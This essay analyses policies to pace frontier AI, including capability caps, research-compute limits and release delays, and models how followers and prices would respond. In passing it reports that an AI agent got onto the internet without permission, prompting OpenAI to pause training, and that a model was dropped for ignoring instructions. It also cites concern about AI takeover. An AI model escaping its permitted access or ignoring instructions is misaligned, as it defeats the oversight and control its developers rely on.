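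Progress might speed up even under a limit on research compute. According to Epoch AI, the outcome depends on r, the returns to research: each time the total research ever done doubles, software becomes 2^r times as efficient. Suppose the number of chips is fixed and AI systems do all the research, so that better software gives proportionally more research per year. Each doubling of total research then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. That is about 0.7 times as long if r is 1.5, so progress accelerates on the same chips, but about 1.4 times as long if r is 0.5, so progress slows down. Estimates of r range from below 1 to above 1.

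Epoch's article gives two reasons to distrust these estimates. Some are based on the assumption that software improves only threefold a year, so r may be higher. But they also attribute gains from larger training runs to researchers, so r may be lower. The article's author leans towards thinking that a shortage of compute would prevent a runaway acceleration, but still gives about a 15% chance that software will improve 100,000-fold in a year.

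*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) examines how much such researchers could achieve without larger training runs. Economists usually write

C = A × T,

where C is capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T training compute. If T is fixed and A doubles, C doubles too. The paper contrasts this with an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to make use of them. Once A has outgrown T, further discoveries add nothing until T rises. It regards the usual formula as conclusively refuted, which seems too strong given how small the experiments on scale-dependence have been.

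In the extreme case, AI researchers under a training-compute ceiling would develop only methods that need larger training runs than the ceiling allows. No developer bound by the ceiling could use these methods, and neither could a small follower without enough chips. A rival outside the law that had the chips could use them if it obtained them, and the leaders could use them once the ceiling was lifted. Lifting the ceiling after it had held progress back for years might then cause a sudden jump.

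The outcome would be different if most progress came from data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examined whether a lack of data might stop AI-run research from accelerating, and concluded that it would only slow the acceleration. AI systems could also build practice tasks that might improve other models without a larger pretraining run. Epoch AI considers this possible but doesn't know how much improvement it could bring.

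## How competition changes when the strongest models are held still

How fast followers improve also depends on how much they spend, and a cap would change what they gain by spending. Suppose a follower needs nine months to build and release a model designed to match today's best. If the leader gains 15 points a year, that model will be about 11 points behind when it is released, but it will be level if a cap holds the leader still.

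A model at the cap would also stay among the best for as long as the cap lasted. Today the top model loses its place quickly. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

For example, a follower might spend $300 million on a model that earns $50 million a month until customers move to something stronger. If they leave after five months, the follower loses $50 million. If a two-year cap keeps stronger models off the market and nothing else changes, the model earns $1.2 billion. But other followers will make the same calculation, and once several offer equally strong models, customers can pick the cheapest. If competition pushes earnings down to $12.5 million a month, the follower only breaks even over the two years.

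*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fear that is common among investors even without a cap. They worry that models will become a commodity if open ones stay nearly as good at a fraction of the cost, which would be disastrous for the leaders' profit margins.

Equal models don't always lead to a price war, though. Moonshot's Kimi K3 may score higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 in tests by Cloutier and colleagues, but they prefer Fable for daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it. Companies whose models have reached a cap could compete on such software, and the more their products differ, the more each could charge.

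### A model of level and trailing rivals

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) modeled this trade-off in *Competition and Innovation*. Each industry in their model has two firms, which are either level or one step apart. A step is an improvement that lowers production costs, and a firm that spends more on research can expect its next step sooner. When a leader takes another step, its rival automatically copies the leader's previous method, so the gap never exceeds one step.

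Fiercer competition makes evenly matched firms try harder to get ahead, because competing on price leaves them little profit. A firm that is behind tries less hard, because catching up would only bring it into that price competition. Among British listed firms between 1973 and 1994, Aghion and his colleagues found that patenting was highest at moderate levels of competition. Hashmi (2013) found a mildly negative relationship between competition and patenting in American data, so the pattern may not be general.

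To apply the model to AI, let each step be a stronger model. A sole leader earns a profit of 1 a year, its follower earns nothing, and two level firms earn s each. Research that produces n steps a year on average costs n²/2 a year. If the firms are very patient and the follower gets no free help in catching up, the model gives

level firm: n₀ = √(2(1 − s)),

follower: n₁ = √(n₀² + 2) − n₀.

Now suppose a permanent cap bars both firms from taking the next step. Firms that are level stop trying to build stronger models, but a follower can still catch up. Catching up takes 1/n years on average, so the follower spends n/2 on research in total and misses s/n in profit while it is behind. The sum n/2 + s/n is smallest when n = √(2s).

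If the cap restricts only the leader, the follower can become the sole leader, and the old leader can't respond. The follower then stands to gain a profit of 1 instead of s, so its best level of effort is √2, about 1.41.

| Profit of each level firm | Follower's effort without a cap | Cap binds both | Cap binds only the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hardly any competition) | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
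| 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.41 |
| 0.05 (fierce price competition) | 0.60 | 0.32 | 1.41 |

A cap on everyone makes the follower try harder only if a firm tied with its rival earns more than a fifth of what a sole leader earns. A cap on the leader alone roughly doubles the follower's effort, however fierce the competition, because the follower could win the whole market above the cap. This is a reason to doubt the assumption of constant budgets in the earlier estimates of catch-up time, at least for rivals the law doesn't cover.

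These numbers come from a very simple model, and the real effect could be much smaller. Ten equally matched companies would have less profit to share than two. If followers expect the cap to end before their next model is ready, they have no reason to change their plans. A Chinese company that wants to double its research may not be able to get the chips.

The history of disk drives offers some support for the idea that followers try harder. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, studied the industry from 1971 to 1988, when manufacturers competed to store data more densely. Firms that trailed the leader tended to improve their drives more than the leader did. The usual explanation is that a follower's new product can take customers from everyone, while a leader's mostly replaces its own sales. However, those followers could hope to overtake the leader, and a cap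 on everyone would rule that out. The disk-drive evidence is therefore more relevant to a cap that binds only the leaders.

### Leaders can sell cheaper models too

A leader at the capability cap can still compete by offering a cheaper model. Improvements in Aghion's original economic model reduce costs, which the cap doesn't forbid, so rivals tied at the cap would still have a strong reason to make them.

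OpenAI's decisions in September 2026 suggest what followers might face. It abandoned its planned GPT-6.1 Astra because the model often ignored instructions and behaved unpredictably in tests. One day later it released the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* claims that Sol nearly matches GPT-6 Astra, the company's best model on sale, in agentic coding, computer use and professional work.

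Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, while Sol costs $2 and $10. A job with a million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens would cost $20 with Astra and $4 with Sol. A follower that charges $5 for the same job would be cheaper than Astra but more expensive than Sol.

OpenAI can't have built Sol in a day, so it would probably have released the model even if GPT-6.1 Astra had gone well. The episode shows that a leader can have a cheap model ready when it holds back a strong one, but it doesn't show that holding back a model lowers prices. The claim that Sol is nearly as good also comes from OpenAI, and a lower price doesn't prove that the model costs a fifth as much to run.

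Market leaders often hesitate to sell a cheap product that takes sales from their expensive one. Under a cap, they would hesitate less as followers got close, because they would lose those sales anyway. Anthropic, which raised about $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, could also afford to sell at a loss for a long time if it wanted to keep followers out.

Customers might not get cheaper AI sooner, though. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is already falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. Part of the pressure to cut prices comes from new top models, which make last year's harder to sell at a high price. A cap would remove that pressure, and the leader may keep its prices up until a competitor catches up.

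After the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, naval rivalry moved to a weaker class of ship. The treaty limited the total tonnage of battleships that the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy could keep. It also limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but not the number of cruisers. The navies then competed in cruisers, building many of them right up to the limit, until the London treaty of 1930 restricted those too. AI companies under a cap might similarly build many models just below it. One difference is that anyone can copy an open-weight model for almost nothing, while each cruiser had to be built.

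### Where the money, staff and chips would go

If the leaders stopped their largest training runs, followers might hope to hire the leaders' researchers, attract their investors and rent their chips. In a podcast episode about slowing AI, 80,000 Hours argues that a company that holds back loses customers, investors and its best researchers to rivals that don't.

Anthropic's recent delay has so far given little support to the claim that researchers would leave. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety, monitoring and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. These people are still at Anthropic. The company also continues smaller-scale research, which makes up for some of the delay. A cap that lasted years might be different, since some researchers would want to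 work on stronger models elsewhere.

Investors didn't seem to mind the delay either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's trading in a company that had been public for less than two weeks is weak evidence, and the essay announcing the delay also asked for laws that would slow competitors. But lower spending could also please investors. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race for the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch.

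ChinaTalk expects a slowdown to hurt the American labs' revenue but doubts that all the lost revenue would go to Chinese labs. The six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours. If they took over a tenth of the two American companies' business at the same prices, their revenue would roughly double. If they charged a fifth as much, it would grow by only about 20%, which wouldn't pay for many more chips.

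Whether a cap makes computing power cheaper depends on which runs it stops. SemiAnalysis estimates that pretraining takes only about 7% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute by late 2026. The AI computing capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If the two companies' total capacity also doubles every nine months, it grows by 7% in less than a month. Stopping pretraining alone would therefore hardly affect the market.

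A limit on all research and training would free far more chips, since later training takes another 55% by the same estimate. The leaders would probably use many of those chips to serve customers, such as by letting models reason for longer or cutting prices. Chip rents would fall noticeably only if the leaders ran out of profitable uses or ordered fewer new chips.

Even then, the gain for followers might be modest. If rents fell by 20%, the same budget would buy 25% more compute. At 3.25 months per doubling, the rate implied by the Institute for Progress's estimate, that equals about one month of progress. If rents halved, the gain would be a little over three months.

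Some followers couldn't use the cheaper chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Data centres in Asia have had spare capacity since the United States tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. Cheaper compute would mainly help followers that can legally rent it, such as smaller American and European companies.

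### The year GPT-4 stayed on top

The longest recent period without a new leading model began when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. No model passed it on the ECI until February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus narrowly took the lead with 126.9 points to GPT-4's 125.8. No model since has led for much more than three months, according to The Decoder.

Cloutier and colleagues measured open-weight models in this period and the months after it by combining four tests and setting the best score of the era to 100. Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9 in mid-2023, and Llama 3.1 scored 86 a year later. In December 2024 DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1, almost level with OpenAI's GPT-4o at 95.5. The frontier had barely risen above GPT-4 because OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster rather than smarter.

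Followers caught up and the leader competed on price, as might happen under a cap. But the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 had brought a rush of investment into AI, which would have helped followers even if the leader had kept improving. GPT-4 was also unusually far ahead when it came out, so its long lead may reflect how long rivals needed to match it.

Followers have also caught up faster in later periods, when the strongest models kept improving. An open-weight model took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview in tests of that period. In 2026 Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 took 6 months to match OpenAI's GPT-5.2. So followers can catch up with a particular model while the leaders keep improving. We can't tell from these times whether followers would have been quicker if the leaders had stopped, because each one measures the time to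 reach a fixed score.

OpenAI was also working on reasoning, and it released o1-preview seven weeks after Llama 3.1 appeared. A capability ceiling at GPT-4's level would have prevented that release. Under a weaker kind of limit, a leader could keep preparing its next advance, and followers who had spent heavily to catch up might fall behind again as soon as the limit ended.

### What rivals did after OpenAI's pauses

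OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are the closest thing to a test of a cap among today's companies. OpenAI paused some training in August, then paused part of the training of its most advanced models after an agent got onto the internet without permission on 20 September. At the end of September, it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra.

Other leading developers kept releasing models. On 23 October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had an ECI of 166 and was closer to the frontier than any Google model had been since February, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 still shared first place. By 11 November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had set a record ECI of 174. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

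A pause at one company therefore didn't stop the strongest models from improving. But the pauses probably didn't cause these releases, since Google and Anthropic must have begun work on most of the models before September. Anthropic was also getting faster for other reasons. WPXI reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought help from AI explained much of the difference.

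The cheaper followers seem to have lost ground. In September, Mozilla estimated that open-weight models were three to six months behind, Tom's Hardware reports, while Chinese models may now be as much as nine months behind. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and Fable 5.2 scored 65. Changes to the index explain part of that gap. Chip rules, defences against distillation and Fable 5.2's record score may explain some of the rest, but that record wouldn't exist if a cap had stopped every leader. We therefore can't tell from this evidence how followers would do if nobody could move the frontier.

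The episode better illustrates why companies dislike stopping alone. Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Six weeks is nearly as long as the median model has stayed on top of the ECI, and it is close to the average of 51 days that Cloutier and colleagues calculate between releases by OpenAI and Anthropic since 2025.

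80,000 Hours warns that pausing could put a company further behind as AI does more of the research. If OpenAI stops for a month today, its rivals gain about a month on it. If AI systems did all of a rival's research, they might do several months' worth in that time. By the same logic, a cap on only some leading developers would become harder to maintain as research became more automated.

### What followers say they will do

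Chinese AI experts rejected US calls to slow frontier research at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026, two days after Amodei and Altman published new essays on slowing down. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI. He said China shouldn't impose restrictions that hinder development "simply because of one concern or another". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the South China Morning Post's 3 December report on the forum.

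Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace of AI development, not powerful people with vested interests, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. If Chinese companies followed market forces, they would have a strong reason to try harder under a cap on American companies alone, as in the last column of the table above.

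Both men were open to some limits. Gao would accept restrictions on systems that can go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong compared AI to civil aviation, which keeps innovating under strict safety rules, and called for mandatory incident reporting. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, warned that leading companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set. A narrow ban on certain abilities might therefore be easier to agree on with China than a general cap.

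But these men advise the government or lead research institutes. They don't run Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba, and they were responding to American proposals, not planning what to do if the Americans stop. Chinese companies might also care more about gaining users than about technical leadership for a while. An expert quoted in South China Morning Post's *Why US should adopt ‘Chinese approach’ in AI* (2025) said that leaders naturally want to advance, while followers usually publish their models openly to win adopters. A follower with that strategy could catch up with a capped leader and then spend its money on getting its models adopted instead of overtaking.

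The leaders' promises depend partly on what followers do. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them, as 80,000 Hours points out. A voluntary cap with such an exception could end as soon as one follower passed it. Altman and Brockman now propose shared safety standards and limits, which would change over time, on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. If followers expect such a limit to rise every year, they will have less time to profit from catching up than under a fixed cap, and more reason to keep investing in stronger models.

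## Four kinds of cap compared from the same starting gap

To compare the four policies from the same starting gap, suppose the leader's best score on the ECI is 160 and rises by 15 points a year. The follower trails by 8.75 points, or seven months, which is the average lag Epoch AI found for Chinese models. Half of the follower's progress comes from its own work and half from learning from the leader, so by the catch-up equation it would gain only 7.5 points a year if nobody were ahead of it. Without a cap, both gain 15 points a year and the gap stays the same.

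Without a cap, matching the leader's best model gets more expensive each year. The figures ChinaTalk uses imply that the leaders' effective compute grows about thirteenfold a year. Suppose a training run that matches the leader's best model costs $100 million today, and compute efficiency triples every year. That cost then rises by a factor of 13/3, or about 4.3, each year and reaches $1.9 billion after two years. A follower that distils pays less, but its cost also rises.

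### A capability ceiling on the leaders

If a law holds only the leader at 160, the follower catches up after just under ten months and then moves ahead by 7.5 points a year. After two years it scores about 169, which puts it ahead by roughly the size of the original gap. Without the cap, the follower would have been at 181 and the leader at 190, so the best model in the world is 21 points weaker than it would have been.

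Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, want to regulate American companies first, partly because this would slow China too. The follower does slow down in the example, but it still overtakes.

Matching the leader gets much cheaper because the level to match stays fixed. The $100 million run costs $33 million after a year and $11 million after two. If efficiency improved at half its usual speed because the leaders did less research, the run would still fall to $33 million after two years. The law doesn't apply to the follower, so it adds nothing to the follower's costs.

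Prices for work at the 160 level should fall once the follower reaches that level, or a little earlier if the leader tries to keep its customers. Above 160, the follower has no competitor and can charge what it likes, unless it publishes its weights. In that case, any company with enough chips can sell the same model.

### A limit on the leaders' research compute

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States could limit research without giving up its main advantage over China, which is compute rather than a lead of a few months. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if both have equally capable AI. The speed advantage is smaller than the compute advantage because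 some research has to be done in sequence. For example, a team often has to see the result of one experiment before designing the next.

If research speed grows as compute to the power x, these two figures give

3.5^x = 1.9, so x = ln 1.9 / ln 3.5 ≈ 0.51.

Speed is then roughly proportional to the square root of compute, so a lab has to cut its research compute by almost three quarters to halve its speed.

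| Research compute the leader keeps | Research speed it keeps |
|---|---|
| 85% | 92% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 25% | 49% |
| 10% | 31% |

This rests on one rough pair of numbers, so the extreme rows are the least reliable.

Suppose a law halves the leader's research compute, and its models then improve at 70% of their old speed, or 10.5 points a year. The gap narrows from 8.75 points to 5.7 after one year and 4.5 after two, and eventually settles at 3.5. The follower never catches up, because it needs the leader's help to gain more than 7.5 points a year. An independent follower, which gains 15 points a year without help, would catch up after 23 months.

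Parrack's figures also fit the assumption that the follower is half-dependent. If a Chinese lab's research is 1.9 times slower, it would gain about 7.9 points a year by itself, roughly half the American lab's 15. But that estimate is based on the difference in chips and doesn't measure how much Chinese labs copy.

One of Parrack's more optimistic suggestions is that the United States could use, say, twice as much compute for research as China and still increase its lead. By the square-root rule, twice the compute gives about 1.4 times the speed, so if the Chinese lab gains 7.5 points a year on its own, the American lab gains 10.7. The lead grows if the Chinese lab can't copy anything, but if it can, the lead shrinks from 8.75 points to about 3.7. Parrack does want American labs to use the time to protect themselves against espionage, and his claim depends heavily on their success.

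His argument about using AI is stronger. Suppose China has one unit of compute, the United States has nine, and each spends half a unit on research. China then has half a unit left to run its models, and the United States has 8.5, or 17 times as much. Even if Chinese models became just as good, the United States could run far more of them in its economy and its military.

Parrack also thinks a slower pace may reduce overall progress only a little because it prevents setbacks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. A lab that gave up 15% of its research compute would lose about four weeks of progress a year, and avoiding one such setback might save more time than that. A lab that gave up half would lose more than three and a half months a year, which is harder to recover.

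### What could go wrong with the compute advantage

Parrack considers three objections: China might pool its compute while the United States can't, export controls might fail, and the United States might lose its lead by accident.

Pooling would seriously weaken a comparison between single labs. If four Chinese labs of equal size combined their chips, they would have slightly more compute than a leading American lab, and the American lab's research would no longer be faster. The United States as a whole would still have nine times as much compute, but several companies own it. Those companies could respond by pooling some of theirs, though they might need an antitrust waiver. Regulators could also adjust the limit to the size of the largest Chinese project.

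The outlook for export controls is uncertain. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented foreign chips provide about a fifth of China's compute and a third of what it can use to train its most advanced models. The November rule requires a licence for rentals above the equivalent of about 760 H100s, but according to the article, the Commerce Department may not enforce it.

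If the controls failed and China's compute doubled, the leading American lab's compute advantage would fall from 3.5 times to 1.75 times, and its research would be only about 1.3 times as fast. It could then give up 43% of its research compute, instead of 71%, before a Chinese lab working alone matched its speed. The controls therefore largely determine how strict a limit the United States can set without losing its lead in research speed.

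An American lab that lost its lead by accident might be able to regain it. If the lab is five points behind when the government lifts the cap, and it goes back to gaining 15 points a year while the Chinese lab gains 7.9, it will draw level in about eight and a half months. It could catch up sooner by learning from the Chinese models. But Parrack's figure of 1.9 applies to labs with equally capable AI, and a lab with better AI might also have better automated researchers. Counting on catching up later therefore becomes riskier as AI does more of the research.

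### A setback or a lasting slowdown

ChinaTalk is also optimistic about a limit on inputs such as compute. It expects the limit to erase a good part of the American lead, but probably not all of it. It reasons that each further step in capability takes several times as much compute, so a lab that gives up a large share of its chips loses only a few steps.

This reasoning is slightly different from Parrack's. At 3.25 months of progress per doubling of compute, a lab that loses half its compute falls back 3.25 months once, then continues at its old speed if its remaining compute keeps growing as before. By the square-root rule, it loses about 3.6 months every year. The two estimates are close after one year, but after three years they are 3.25 months and nearly 11 months. A government that wants to keep a seven-month lead could accept the one-time loss indefinitely, but not the loss that grows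 each year.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) supports the more optimistic approach if compute, not research labour, is the main bottleneck on AI progress. On that assumption, it links the pace of progress to the growth of compute, so a company whose compute keeps growing at the old rate should also progress at the old rate after the initial setback. The model would not hold if AI systems began to accelerate software research without more chips, as many supporters of a limit fear they will.

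It therefore matters whether a limit is a fixed number of chips or a percentage. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of compute that AI companies use to make models more capable. Each company would log every job on its chips, classify it by purpose and let an independent auditor check the totals. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for this research and 19% to serve customers.

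A 15% cap would leave this company with less than a quarter of its research compute and about 48% of its research speed. But if its total compute doubled every nine months, the capped share would match its old research budget after about 19 months. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's agreement.

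Under a research-compute limit, the cost of matching the leader still rises, but more slowly. If half the research compute gives 70% of the speed, a training run that matches the leader costs about $400 million after two years, compared with $1.9 billion without a limit.

The limit also frees more of the leaders' chips to serve customers. In Larsen and Dean's example, cutting capabilities research to about a fifth of the company's compute raises the share for customers from 19% to 51%. The company can then do 2.7 times as much AI work for customers, and it will probably have to lower prices to sell it all.

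Lower prices would be hardest on followers with no other business. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai are unprofitable and have to keep releasing new models to raise money. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have other income. So a research limit might narrow the gap between the best Chinese and American models while driving some Chinese labs out of business.

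### Redirecting research instead of halting it

IFP proposes a limit that would start only if automated AI research became dangerous enough. Experts would first specify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set risk thresholds for them. If a company passed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and chips from that research to other work, such as serving customers, building new applications, making models safer, or helping society withstand attacks and accidents.

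The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, would draw up guidelines with companies and outside experts. The guidelines would cover how much human oversight automated research needs, which research methods are less risky, and how to move researchers and chips without ruining the companies. IFP wants them ready in advance but doesn't think the current level of automation justifies using them. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues add that they aren't certain the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the drawbacks.

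IFP says AI might still improve much faster than today under its plan, so followers wouldn't necessarily catch up. Suppose automation would double the leader's speed to 30 points a year, but the thresholds limit it to 20. If the follower's own speed stays at 7.5, the gap still grows from 8.75 points towards 14.6, but without the thresholds it would grow towards 26.

Cheaper models could gain more from the redirected resources. If leaders put more chips and engineers into applications, their products would get better and cheaper, making it harder for followers to win business. But smaller companies that build on the leaders' models would benefit.

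One of IFP's criteria is that a policy shouldn't systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries. IFP therefore recommends tighter chip controls and measures against distillation as well. How well the plan meets this criterion will depend on the thresholds, which CAISI has yet to write. If only American companies had to observe a threshold, it would favour a foreign follower that had reached it.

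### Holding finished models back

In ChinaTalk's second scenario, American labs keep building models at full speed but test them for longer before releasing them. Suppose learning from the leading American models saves Chinese labs six months, and American labs hold their models back for six extra months. Chinese labs then wait six months longer for new models to learn from. American customers get new models later, but Chinese models are also delayed, so the gap between released American and Chinese models may hardly change.

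In the example, the leader keeps gaining 15 points a year internally but publishes nothing new for six months, then releases each model six months late. The follower learns only from released models.

| Months since the delay began | Gap to the leader's best released model | Gap to the leader's best internal model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.75 points | 8.75 points |
| 6 | 2.7 | 10.2 |
| 12 | 4.8 | 12.3 |
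| 24 | 7.1 | 14.6 |

After six months, the follower has fallen further behind, but an outsider who compares the models on sale would conclude that it had almost caught up. Once the follower runs out of old models to learn from, its releases slow down. The public gap grows back towards seven months, and the internal gap grows towards 13.

The internal gap grows less if much of the follower's help comes from other sources, such as researchers it hires from the leader or resold training data. If the follower didn't depend on the leader at all, the public gap would shrink to about one month and the internal gap would stay at seven months. ChinaTalk expects that the delay would preserve the true gap and might widen it.

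The first signs would probably appear in smaller updates. Lin quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who says that defences against distillation affect the later training of such updates in the near term, while a shortage of rented chips matters most for the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. A release delay would have a similar effect to those defences, except that old models would remain available.

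After two years, a training run that matches the best released model costs about $520 million, because that model is six months older. Customers can't buy the leader's newest model, but at first the leader and the follower sell nearly equal models, so the leader may have to cut its prices.

The delay also gives the leader's own staff exclusive use of that model for longer, which makes a concern raised by Fist and Khan more serious. They worry that faster progress would widen the gap between what companies have and what the public can use, which might give one company a large advantage in areas such as cyber operations or persuasion.

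### A capability ceiling on everyone

If the ceiling at 160 also applies to the follower, the follower approaches the leader at the same speed as under a leaders-only ceiling for the first ten months, but then it must stop. After two years both are at 160, instead of 190 for the leader and 181 for the follower.

A government that caps its own companies first therefore has almost ten months to bring the follower into the agreement before the follower moves ahead, or seven months if the follower is independent. That is very little time to negotiate a treaty with inspections like those in the MIRI draft or Plan A, so the government would have to do much of the preparation before the cap starts.

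A matching training run costs about $11 million after two years, as it does under the leaders-only ceiling, but the follower also has to show that it complies. A safety check that costs $5 million adds 5% to a $100 million run and 45% to an $11 million one. If regulators required the same checks of everyone, the checks could easily cost a follower more than the training.

Prices should fall furthest under this policy, as long as enough companies can afford the checks to compete at the ceiling.

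### When the cap ends

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, an essay from the GPT-4 period, examines what happens after a limit on training compute. It uses "overhang" to mean how far leading labs could quickly improve their systems if the law allowed it, especially by training with more compute. A cap causes a sudden jump only if either the cap ends suddenly or companies find a way around it, and the leaders can quickly return to where they would have been without it.

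Two extreme cases illustrate the second condition. In one, chips keep getting cheaper and ideas keep accumulating during a pause, so a lab then jumps to the level it would have reached without the pause. In the other, a two-year pause puts the lab two years behind. AI Impacts expects something in between but doesn't know where. It suggests asking how much weaker than GPT-4 a model trained with the same compute in 2018 would have been.

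A full return is unlikely because labs learn from each model they build. A training run of 10^28 FLOP probably goes better if the lab did one of 10^27 the year before. Better models also bring in revenue, investment, researchers and useful data, and help with research. A lab under a cap gets less of each of these benefits.

AI Impacts also doubts that labs could make up for smaller training runs by working harder on algorithms, because researchers can't easily switch between the two kinds of work. That objection is weaker now that spare chips can run automated researchers.

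Suppose everyone has been under the ceiling for two years, so the leader and follower are both at 160 when it ends. The leader returns to gaining 15 points a year, and half of the follower's speed still depends on the leader. The table shows the gap if the leader first jumps by none, half or all of the 30 points it missed and the follower doesn't jump.

| Leader's jump | Gap just after the jump | After one year | After two years |
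|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 points | 5.0 points | 7.2 points |
| 15 points | 15 | 11.4 | 9.9 |
| 30 points | 30 | 17.8 | 12.6 |

In all three cases the gap returns towards the original 8.75 points. Even if the leader has saved up nothing, the follower's gain doesn't last, because the leader's research is still faster. The gain lasts only if the follower has become better at research in the meantime. A follower that has also stored up chips and ideas could make a jump of its own, which would reduce the gap in the last two rows.

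When a leaders-only ceiling ends, the leader is about nine points behind the follower. If it gets no jump and learns nothing from the follower, it needs about 14 months to catch up. With a full jump, it is 21 points ahead almost immediately.

The end of a research-compute limit could be abrupt, because a company can move chips from customers back to research much faster than it can build a new data centre, though it would still have to do the research it had missed. The end of a release delay is certain to cause a jump, but only in the models available to the public. The leader can publish six months of finished models at once, and followers can start to learn from them the same day.

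According to AI Impacts, a ceiling could end suddenly if the law expires, a court strikes it down, or a government repeals it after a rival's unexpected success. Raising the ceiling gradually would avoid a jump, but the follower's gain would last only if the ceiling rises slowly enough. If it rises by 15 points a year, the leader can use the whole increase and the follower falls behind again. The two stay level if it rises by 7.5 points a year or less, because the follower can then keep up by itself.

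The final table shows the position after two years, while each policy is still in force. The training cost starts at $100 million, and efficiency is assumed to triple every year.

| Policy | Follower's progress in two years | Gap after two years | Cost of matching the leader's best released model | Price of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 30 points | 8.75 points behind | $1.9 billion | Falls for any given level, but the newest models stay expensive |
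| Capability ceiling on leaders | 18 points | 9 points ahead | $11 million | Falls up to the ceiling; the follower sets the price above it |
| Half the research compute for leaders | 25 points | 4.5 points behind | $400 million | Falls as leaders serve more customers |
| Six-month release delay | 24 points | 14.6 points behind internally, 7.1 publicly | $520 million | May fall early, but the newest models reach buyers late |
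| Capability ceiling on everyone | 8.75 points | None | $11 million plus compliance | Probably falls furthest |
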